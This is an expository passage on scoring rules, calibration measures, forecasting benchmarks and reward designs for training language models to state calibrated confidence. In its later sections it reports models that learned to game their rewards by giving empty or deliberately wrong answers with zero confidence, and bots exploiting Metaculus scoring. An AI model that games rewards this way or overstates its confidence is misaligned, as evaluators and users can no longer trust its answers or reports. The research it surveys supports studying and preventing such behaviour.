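A forecaster's regret is her total penalty minus the total for someone who reported the base rate every time. Her U-calibration error is her largest regret under any proper rule whose penalties stay within fixed limits. These limits exclude the logarithmic rule. Checking only rules that each correspond to a single threshold is enough to estimate the error within a factor of two.

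Good calibration guarantees a low U-calibration error. The overconfident model described earlier said 0.9 when 80% of the statements were true and 0.1 when 20% were true. At a threshold of 0.15, its users lose 0.10 on average, while users of the base rate lose 0.075. Correcting the model's credences to 0.8 and 0.2 removes the difference. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) notes that no relabelling of a perfectly calibrated model's credences can improve its score under any bounded proper rule. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) points out that when a model is poorly calibrated, the best correction for one user may be bad for another. It shows that a single correction can still do about as well for every user as any correction that keeps the credences in the same order.

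But calibration isn't necessary. Suppose a forecaster should say 50% every day but adds a different tiny amount each time. She never repeats a forecast, so the standard measure of calibration error becomes very large, even though her users hardly notice the difference.

Forecasters can also keep U-calibration error low while learning from each day's outcome. Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2024) emphasize in *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* that the average outcome is the best constant forecast in hindsight under every proper rule. The method therefore reports the average so far, with random noise added because a sequence of outcomes could otherwise keep the forecast on the wrong side of someone's threshold. The regret over T days then grows no faster than about √T under any bounded proper rule.

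The original method's noise increased regret for users with easier problems. In *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration*, Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a place where it never rains. Over a million-day run, the original method would have at least a 12% chance of forecasting certain rain on almost every one of the first thousand days. Their method adds noise that shrinks as evidence accumulates. It keeps the √T guarantee, apart from slowly growing factors, and under smooth rules such as Brier its regret grows only logarithmically with T.

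### What is left without a decision-maker

Murphy diagrams still make sense when nobody will act. If we treat each threshold as one of Horowitz's guesses between a statement and a coin, the curve shows how much a person's credences reduce her chance of guessing correctly. If Clyde's curve stays below Bonnie's, we can say he is more accurate without knowing which strictly proper rule is the right measure of accuracy. If the curves cross, we can say that neither is more accurate overall. That is a reasonable answer in philosophy, but a developer can't train a model on it, because training needs a single number.

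U-calibration loses more of its purpose, since it was designed to protect unknown users. With no users, we learn from it only that always reporting the base rate wouldn't have scored much better under any bounded proper rule. Bonnie passes this test perfectly. Both methods also need the true answers, so we can't apply them to forests that nobody counts.

Selten's symmetry argument supports the Brier rule, while consistency across steps supports the logarithmic rule. Neither argument depends on decisions, but neither seems strong enough to determine the choice for a single yes-or-no question with no stakes. The Brier rule has a practical advantage if a model sometimes outputs 0% or 100% by mistake, because one such answer has only a limited effect on the model's average score. The logarithmic rule is more natural if the question is one step in a longer answer. In either case, a grader should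 choose the rule before seeing the scores, because choosing afterwards could let the grader decide which model wins.

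## How evaluations grade the credences of language models

Most tests of language models mark answers right or wrong and don't ask for credences, so they use neither the Brier rule nor the logarithmic rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine mark answers this way and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may rate lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

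Right-or-wrong marking gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can't lower a score. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions, and their best guesses on the other 40 are right a quarter of the time. If one abstains on those 40 and the other guesses, the one that guesses scores 70 to the other's 60, even though it gives 30 wrong answers and the other gives none.

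Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why models keep hallucinating, which means stating plausible falsehoods. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. We can expect some errors of this kind after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text, because birthdays follow no pattern and a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

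But a finished model could still answer that it doesn't know. According to the paper, models often don't because developers tune them to do well on tests that penalize this answer. Giving a model a search engine doesn't change the incentive, because guessing still has a better expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

### Announcing the threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with credence p in its best answer then expects

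p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from giving it. This is positive exactly when p is above t. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 a penalty of 3 (the paper has 2, a slip), and 0.9 a penalty of 9. A target of 0 is ordinary right-or-wrong marking.

In the earlier example, with a target of 0.5, the cautious model still scores 60, but the guesser drops to 40. With a target of 0.75, the guesser scores −20.

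This has the same structure as Alice's umbrella decision. A model that withholds a right answer misses 1 point, and a model that gives a wrong one loses t/(1 − t). Dividing both by their sum gives 1 − t and t, the penalties of a threshold decision at t. The scheme is therefore merely proper. With a target of 0.75, models with credences of 0.76 and 0.99 both answer and are scored the same way, so the test gives no incentive to distinguish between those credences.

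A grader can estimate a model's credence more closely by varying the confidence target. If the model answers a question at targets of 0.5 and 0.75 but declines at 0.9, its credence is presumably between 0.75 and 0.9. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right exceeds the target and declines otherwise. They suggest checking this by comparing the model's accuracy and error rates across targets.

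The scheme becomes strictly proper if the targets are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The stakes at a target of t are 1/(1 − t), the weight function discussed earlier for absolute distance. A grader who prefers the Brier rule can award 1 − t points for a right answer and subtract t for a wrong one, which gives half the Brier penalty on average.

The proposal suits questions without stakes fairly well. Kalai and colleagues say a penalty would ideally reflect the harm a mistake might do, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the user and the application. An announced target is fair even if it is arbitrary or random. A trivia question can have a target of 0.9 even though nothing depends on the answer. Some entrance exams in India similarly deduct marks for wrong answers.

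This approach requires reliable marking. Several of the ten benchmarks use a language model as the marker, and such models sometimes mark wrong guesses as right. If the marker does this for 10% of wrong answers and the target is 0.5, a model with a credence of 0.45 has a 50.5% chance of being marked right, so it should answer even though its credence is below the target.

### Expected calibration error

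Researchers who do ask models for credences often report the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sort the answers into bins by stated credence, for example 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. In each bin they take the gap between the average stated credence and the share of answers that were right. The error is the average of these gaps, with each bin counting in proportion to the number of answers in it:

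ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average credence|.

Murphy's calibration error works the same way, except that it squares the gaps. The overconfident model from earlier assigned 0.9 to statements that were true 80% of the time and 0.1 to statements that were true 20% of the time, so its expected calibration error is 0.10.

The measured error depends on the width of the bins. Suppose a model gives a credence of 72% to each of fifty statements, of which 41 are true, and 78% to each of another fifty, of which 34 are true. With bins ten points wide, all hundred answers fall in the same bin, where the average credence is 75% and 75 statements are true, so the error is zero. With bins five points wide, the two groups fall in separate bins, the model is off by ten points in each, and the error is 0.10.

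A more serious problem is that honesty can lower a model's score. A model that reports the base rate for every statement gets a perfect score, however little it knows, and on a short list of questions an honest and well-informed model does worse. Suppose a model has credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in two unrelated statements, and these match the real chances.

| Reports | Average ECE | Average Brier penalty |
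|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

If a model has credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in two independent statements and reports them honestly, the statements fall into separate bins. The fraction of true statements in each bin is then either 0 or 1, so it can't match the reported credence. If the model reports 0.5 for both, they share a bin, and there is an 82% chance that exactly one is true, which makes the expected calibration error zero. With only one question, expected calibration error is the absolute distance between the reported credence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

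Longer lists reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose a list has 1,000 statements, 100 for each probability of being true: 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. A model that assigns every statement its correct probability will have an average error of about 0.03, because of luck within each bin, while a model that assigns 50% to every statement will have an average error of only about 0.01.

Calibration charts plot the share of right answers against credence, rather than reducing everything to one number. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but they note that later training may move models away from calibration. The credences in the charts were the probabilities the model gave to options A to D, not percentages it stated in words.

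### Calibration measures that can't be gamed

Computer scientists call a calibration measure truthful if forecasters who know the real chances can't lower their expected error by reporting anything else. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives the example of a doctor whose hospital assesses her with an untruthful measure, so she has a reason to change her estimates of patients' tumour risk to look better calibrated. According to the paper, no previously known calibration measure was perfectly truthful. The Brier penalty is truthful, but it doesn't measure calibration alone.

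A small change to the binned formula shows that truthfulness is possible. The new formula adds up the differences between stated credences and outcomes (1 for true, 0 for false) in each bin, squares each bin's total, and then adds the squares. In the example with two statements, honest reports and two reports of 0.5 now both have an expected penalty of 0.18, while reports of 1 and 0 have 0.20. If the statements are independent, the expected penalty is the sum of the squared biases in the bins, which is zero for honest reports, plus an amount due to chance. That amount is the same however the reports divide the statements into bins, so moving statements between bins can't bring the expected penalty below that of honest reports.

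Honest reporting still only ties with the two reports of 0.5. A measure of calibration alone can't avoid such ties on long lists of questions, because someone who reports the base rate for every question is calibrated. Such a measure can at best be proper but not strictly proper.

A measure that protects users is harder to make truthful. Honest forecasts have the best expected score under each of the rules that U-calibration considers, but the measure uses a rule selected after the outcomes are known, one under which the honest forecaster was unlucky. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) cites a proof that over T days an honest forecaster's U-calibration error can grow in proportion to √T while another strategy keeps it below a constant. The paper also discusses subsampled smooth calibration error, which is truthful up to a limited margin, and shows that it isn't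 decision-theoretic, so a low error doesn't guarantee low regret for everyone who acts on the forecasts.

### ForecastBench

Forecasting tests ask for probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in the training data. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the rest from sources such as economic databases and Wikipedia.

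The benchmark uses the Brier rule with an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions. Its headline figure is a conversion that Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced because few people can make sense of squared probabilities:

Brier Index = (1 − √average Brier penalty) × 100%.

On this scale, perfect foresight scores 100%, and always saying 50% scores 50%. When the scale was introduced, the superforecasters' penalty of 0.086 became 70.6%, and the best AI systems' penalty of 0.103 became 67.9%. These figures combine calibration with resolution, so they don't measure calibration separately.

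Kučinskas and colleagues originally wrote that the index was strictly proper because a better Brier score always means a better index. Readers pointed out that it is not strictly proper, and a correction followed in March 2026. With a single question, the index's square root undoes the Brier score's squaring and leaves absolute distance, so a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 does best by reporting 100%. If the forecaster has a credence of 0.7 on each of several independent questions, the best report for each is still 100% with two questions, about 87% with three, and very close to 70% with ten.

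The mistake has little effect on the leaderboard. ForecastBench takes the square root only after averaging over hundreds of questions, so it ranks systems in the same order as the Brier rule. If it had taken the root for each question first, it would have ranked them by absolute distance.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions for the first time. A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, which is compatible with equal accuracy but does not establish it.

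The superforecasters' predictions are also old. They made them in 2024, on different questions from the models', so the comparison depends on the adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects to this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute also says that its own extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

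### Metaculus

On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus uses the logarithmic rule to compute a Baseline score of 100 × (1 + log₂ x), where x is the credence reported for the actual outcome. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, someone with a credence of 80% expects 28 points for reporting 80%, 21 for reporting 90% and −34 for reporting 99%. The Peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's. Subtracting that average doesn't change which report maximizes her expected score, as long as she can't influence the others' forecasts.

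Several details of Metaculus's scoring could give forecasters a reason to misreport their credences. Metaculus accepts only credences from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, so a forecaster with a more extreme credence has to round it. It also averages scores over the time a question is open, and some questions can end early. "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can end early only if the answer is yes. If Metaculus averaged over the shorter period, the early days would count for more when the answer was yes, and forecasters could gain by starting close to 100%. Weighting the bridge question by how much traffic turns up has the same flaw. Metaculus avoids it by averaging over the full period and counting the remaining days as zeros.

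In Metaculus tournaments, however, a forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of her total Peer score, or zero if the total is negative. This rewards gambling, since an even chance of 0 or 20 points is worth twice as much on average as a certain 10. Metaculus calls the scheme "essentially proper" when there are many independent questions, because luck then matters less.

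FutureEval is Metaculus's series of contests between bots and professional forecasters. It takes the median forecast of the ten best bots on yes-or-no questions and compares it with that of ten professionals. If the answer is yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' credence ÷ professionals' credence),

so zero is a draw. The following table adds a translation of each average score. It shows the credence the bots would have given to the right answer if the professionals had given it 70%.

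| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer difference, so the contest provides no evidence that the professionals were really better. The improvement since spring is also too small to be significant, unlike the professionals' clear lead in the first half of 2025. Individual professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots together. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth in the separate Metaculus Cup, which ended in September.

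The average score doesn't show how often each side won, or why. In spring, the professionals beat the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Metaculus also found that some bots had exploited the way it scored numerical questions. If the answer had to be a whole number but the question allowed decimals, these bots put all their probability on the whole numbers, while human forecasters had to draw smooth curves. The bots' forecasts weren't dishonest, since they expected a whole number, but their higher scores didn't reflect better knowledge of the answer. Metaculus therefore converted such questions to a format without decimals.

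### Weighting errors by their consequences

A forecast of Tesla's deliveries or the price of petrol, both of which appeared in FutureEval, may guide somebody's decision. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argued in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that researchers should choose their measures with such decisions in mind. They discuss systems that sort cases into two classes, such as patients with and without a disease. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly, was the most common measure at two of the conferences, and fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier or logarithmic rule.

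Accuracy uses a single threshold of 1/2, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad. In criminal sentencing, that would make wrongful imprisonment no worse than wrongful release. Medical papers tend to prefer a measure called AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that divides all its credences by ten keeps the same AUC. This means AUC doesn't reward honest credences over distorted ones that preserve the order.

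Flores and colleagues recommend the Brier or logarithmic rule when the decision threshold is uncertain, or a version restricted to the range of plausible thresholds. For example, doctors deciding on a lymph node biopsy might consider only thresholds between 5% and 20%. The restricted Brier rule then treats any credence above 20% as 20% and any below 5% as 5%. This measures what matters for the biopsy decision, but a model can say 90% instead of 30% without changing its score.

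The recommendation is open to Daoust and Côté-Bouchard's objection when we apply it literally to trivia. If nobody will act on an answer, no range of thresholds is plausible and every answer gets the same grade.

But a developer who asks a model for obscure birthdays usually wants to know how it handles obscure facts in general, and somebody may rely on those. The threshold is then uncertain rather than absent, so Flores and colleagues' own advice favours the Brier or logarithmic rule, applied over the whole range.

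A developer could also weight each question by the consequences of a mistake. Suppose a test has 90 trivia questions and 10 medical ones, and each medical question counts a hundred times as much. If the developer fixes these weights in advance, the total score remains strictly proper, but the trivia questions carry about 8% of the weight. A model could exaggerate its confidence on every trivia question without lowering its grade much. A developer who wants honest credences about trivia therefore has a reason to report the trivia score separately, even if medical mistakes do far more harm.

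## Does training on a proper score give a model calibrated credences?

A language model first learns by predicting a text's next token, which may be a word or part of one. Its penalty is −ln x, where x is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This is the logarithmic rule, so models begin training on a strictly proper rule, mostly with text that has no bearing on any decision.

Strict propriety doesn't guarantee that training will produce the right probabilities, and a model that doesn't reach them could still be badly calibrated.

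### When a low penalty brings calibration

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of this. Logistic regression, a simple method, is used to predict whether a statement is true from a single number, z. For true statements, z is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 3, and for false ones, anywhere from −3 to 1. If half of all statements are true, half of those with z between −1 and 1 are true, and so are all of those with z above 1.

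Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. Of these curves, the one with the lowest logarithmic penalty gives a credence of 79% at z = 0.9, where half the statements are true, and 83% at z = 1.1, where all of them are. The first credence is 29 points too high and the second is 17 points too low, even though the logarithmic rule is strictly proper.

Relabelling the outputs would fix this. Someone could replace every credence between 19% and 81% with 50%, every higher one with 100% and every lower one with 0%. Logistic regression can't make this correction itself. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model is close to calibrated exactly when no simple relabelling would lower its penalty by much, where "simple" means that similar credences get similar adjustments. For the Brier rule,

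(calibration error)² ≤ possible improvement ≤ 2 × (calibration error),

where the calibration error is a smoothed version of the usual measure. So if no simple relabelling can lower a model's Brier penalty by more than 0.0001, its calibration error is at most 0.01.

A large neural network can represent such relabellings with a few extra layers, so training has probably already made any correction that would noticeably lower the penalty. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation rather than a proof. The explanation also requires the penalty in training to be close to the penalty on new cases. Earlier image classifiers memorized small datasets and were poorly calibrated. Many language models see each piece of training text only once, so they have less opportunity to memorize it.

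A model can be calibrated on words without being calibrated on answers, because different strings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", can have the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that a pretrained model will also be calibrated over meanings if it can estimate, from the question alone, how often it would give each answer. Long reasoning can break this condition, since the model may not be able to predict which answer its reasoning will reach. Even perfect calibration of this kind concerns what a text is likely to contain, so if most writers repeat a mistake about redwoods, a model that predicts their writing well will repeat it too.

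### What preference training does

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second rates highly. OpenAI found that GPT-4 lost much of its calibration on multiple-choice questions at this stage. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same pattern more generally, with calibration getting worse even when accuracy improves.

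The ratings used in preference training are not a proper score. According to research reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), rating models tend to score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct. A model trained on those ratings therefore has an incentive to overstate its confidence. Another explanation in that literature is that preference training concentrates probability on one favoured answer and takes it away from others that may be right.

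As of 2026, researchers still report this damage, but they know several ways to repair it. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods on the small model Qwen3-4B over seven tasks. Training the model to predict given answers, which uses the logarithmic rule, produced calibrated confidence, while training it to maximize rewards produced overconfidence. The paper's remedy is to follow the reward training with another round of training on given answers. The alternative is to change the reward.

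### Why a right-or-wrong reward leaves doubt out

Reasoning models learn to write out their thinking before they answer. The standard training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), gives a model a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. The model generates many answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that got higher rewards.

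If the model also states a credence, the credence has no effect on this reward. In the pragmatists' terms, the weight is zero at every threshold, as in the example of the person falling over Antarctica. Unlike absolute distance, the reward therefore doesn't favour false certainty, but it doesn't correct a model that is already overconfident. It also encourages guessing, as right-or-wrong marking does in tests.

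### Paying for the answer and the credence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. A model that gives an answer with a stated credence of q gets

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

Suppose the answer has a chance p of being right. The bonus for correctness is worth p on average, and the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so the model expects

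p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

If an answer has a chance p of being right, the best credence to state is p, which gives an expected reward of p². This rises with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. For example, a candidate answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, while one with a 30% chance has an expected reward of 0.09.

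The bonus is essential because without it, an honest model's expected score is −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 for the better answer, while an answer that is certainly wrong, given with a credence of 0, gets a perfect score of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a credence of 0. Its stated credences were entirely honest and its Brier penalty was perfect, but its accuracy fell to zero.

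The model lowers its penalty by making the outcome easier to predict, like the forecaster whose prediction makes a bank run more likely. This problem doesn't arise when the model is asked how likely it is that the number of redwoods is even, because it can't choose which statement it will be graded on. It also doesn't arise in pretraining, where the next word is already fixed.

### Why the logarithmic rule can fail here

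Suppose we replace the Brier penalty with the logarithmic one and keep the bonus of 1. An honest model now expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward, Brier | Expected reward, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

An answer with a 50% chance of being right gets an average reward of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a credence of 0 gets 0. The model therefore gets more reward on average by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. The logarithmic rule is still strictly proper, so whatever answer the model gives, reporting its actual credence in that answer maximizes its expected reward.

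To avoid this, the expected reward for honesty must never fall as an answer becomes likelier. The tangents show that the slope of this expected reward at any credence is the reward for being right at that credence minus the reward for being wrong. The reward for being right must therefore never be lower than the reward for being wrong, even at a credence of 0. The Brier version only just meets this condition, since a right answer at a credence of 0 gets 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong one. The logarithmic version fails because a right answer at a credence of 0 gets minus infinity, which no finite bonus can offset. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper rule works if the bonus is large enough.

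RLCR also changes how much reward the model gains by improving. Under RLVR, raising its chance of being right by 10 percentage points earns 0.10, whether it starts at 10% or 80%. Under RLCR, the same improvement earns only 0.03 starting from 10%, but 0.17 starting from 80%. The incentive for effort is therefore weaker on questions the model finds hard.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 trivia questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They tested it on complete HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The last three columns give the averages for the unfamiliar sets.

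| Training | Accuracy | Brier | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Brier, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| RLVR and a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

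RLVR reduced calibration error on HotpotQA, but only because the model got more answers right. The model gave nearly every answer a credence between 90% and 100%. On the unfamiliar questions, where its accuracy barely changed, its calibration got worse.

RLCR corrected the overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement in the Brier penalty came from better calibration rather than from better separation of right answers from wrong ones. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and gave every answer a credence of 62.1% would have a penalty of 0.235, and RLCR's penalty of 0.21 is only slightly better.

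The averages for unfamiliar questions also hide large calibration errors on individual datasets. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the RLCR model was right 12% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA it was right 91% of the time and had an error of 0.30, this time because its confidence was too low. The RLVR model's error there was only 0.09, since a model that is always nearly certain looks well calibrated on easy questions.

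After training on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, RLVR and RLCR were almost equally accurate on mathematics (72.9% and 72.7%), but calibration error was 0.26 for RLVR and 0.10 for RLCR. On unfamiliar questions, the errors were 0.49 and 0.25. A version of RLCR first trained on 500 worked examples of how to discuss uncertainty had errors of 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 on unfamiliar questions. However, its accuracy on unfamiliar questions dropped to 43.8%, because it often found the right answer but then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the final answer. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised that accuracy to 49.8%.

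The reward improved calibration much more than the analysis of doubts that RLCR models also write before stating a credence. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without the analysis. RLCR also had lower error than RLVR on HotpotQA with other starting models, at 0.09 versus 0.38 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.23 versus 0.36 for Qwen3-8B.

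The reward trains a model to predict whether its answer will match the answer key, which is not quite the same as whether the answer is true. In one published example, the question was the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the researchers had removed the paragraphs that gave it. The RLVR model answered "American", while the RLCR model answered "French" with a credence of 40%. The key's answer was "Lithuanian-born French", and the marking required an exact match, so "French" would count as wrong.

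### Betting on an answer already given

Another way to stop a model from gaming the score is to fix its answer before training the credence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) does this with the logarithmic rule. The model answers a question, then rates its confidence in the answer as a whole number from 0 to 10. The score trains only the choice of number, so the model gains nothing by answering badly. To avoid infinite penalties, the paper treats 0 and 10 as credences slightly above 0 and slightly below 1.

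Training Llama-3-8B on the trivia set TriviaQA reduced its calibration error from 0.35 to 0.02, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the original model was more confident in the right answer 59% of the time (counting ties as half), and the trained model 86%. On questions with several correct answers, training a separate version reduced the error from 0.53 to 0.08.

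The model trained on trivia was also better calibrated on medical exam questions, where training reduced its calibration error from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA, its calibration error did not improve (0.28 before training, 0.29 after), although its bets separated right from wrong answers better than before.

The same group then used the method for a task in which a credence guides decisions. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) train a system to diagnose patients with one of four abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. One part of the system outputs the most likely condition and a credence, and another decides whether to order a further test or make a diagnosis. The data come from the records of 2,400 real patients.

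Training reduced the calibration error from 0.069 to 0.037. Average accuracy across the four conditions rose from 64.5% to 81.3%, and the average cost of tests fell from $1,522 to $1,296 per patient. However, the system also learned from the correct diagnoses and from a reward for diagnosing accurately and cheaply, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better credences. Removing the part that names a condition and states a credence lowered accuracy by about four points, but this change removed the suggested diagnosis as well as the credence.

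### Several answers at once

A model that gives one answer with a credence of 40% doesn't show how it divides the other 60% among the alternatives. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train Qwen3-8B to give three different answers, each with its own credence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average of the three Brier penalties. An answer with a chance p of being right, given with credence p, adds p − p(1 − p)/3 to the expected reward. This also rises with p, so the model can't increase its expected reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer.

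On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be acceptable, the model trained with a Brier penalty had a calibration error of 0.01 for its first answer, compared with 0.16 for a model trained to give three answers without the penalty. On programming problems, the errors were 0.37 and 0.54, so the first model's calibration was better but still poor.

Results were worse on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. The error for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give only one answer. The error was higher because the model tended to make its three credences add up to 1, as though one of the answers had to be right, when the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. The reward favoured lower credences and the format allowed them, but the model produced them too rarely in training to learn to use them.

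### Gaming outside the laboratory example

Damani and colleagues looked for deliberate mistakes under the logarithmic version of RLCR and found them in an artificial game. The model saw up to five draws from a lottery with unknown odds and had to predict the next one. It soon gave an invalid answer with a credence of 0 almost every time. Under the Brier version, it predicted 34% of the draws correctly. But on HotpotQA, they found no sign of deliberate mistakes under the logarithmic version.

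Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, did find it on practical datasets. They first work out which rewards are safe. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with credence c and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Under mild conditions, honesty and best effort are both optimal (possibly in a tie) exactly when

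f′(c) = w(c)(1 − c) and g′(c) = −w(c)c

for some function w that is never negative, and a right answer gets at least as much as a wrong one as c approaches 0. The first condition is Schervish's theorem again, with w as the weight of each threshold. The second is the extra requirement for a model that chooses its own answers. Tan and colleagues also show that we can build every such reward by averaging Kalai and colleagues' confidence targets with suitable weights, then adding a constant for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones.

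They trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 with various rewards. These are its accuracies on HotpotQA questions from which they had removed two paragraphs at random:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Bonus minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Bonus minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
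| Bonus minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Bonus minus logarithmic penalty ÷ 5.3 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

Doubling the Brier penalty leaves it strictly proper, but an honest answer is then worth 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below one half. The model lost proportionally more accuracy on hard questions than on easy ones, as we would expect if it was choosing which questions to get wrong. Dividing the logarithmic penalty by 5.3 removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, except at credences below about 0.5%. The incentive therefore depends on the size of the penalty relative to the bonus, as well as on the scoring rule.

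We can't tell from the incentive when a model will learn to give up. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the doubled Brier penalty and the full logarithmic penalty each reduced accuracy to almost zero. On another mathematics set, the doubled Brier penalty barely reduced accuracy, even on hard problems where the model was right only a third of the time and could have gained by giving up.

### Strictly proper rules in finite, noisy training

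Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that are all strictly proper and safe from gaming, but penalize overconfidence to different degrees. One, Overconfidence-1000, puts most of its weight on very low thresholds. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct and the model states 90%, the model loses about 0.01 on average under this reward and 0.09 under RLCR. With unlimited training, both rewards should lead the model to state 60%. In practice, the model trained on Overconfidence-1000 remained nearly as overconfident as one trained only on whether its answers were correct, while RLCR's Brier penalty produced good calibration on the same mathematics problems.

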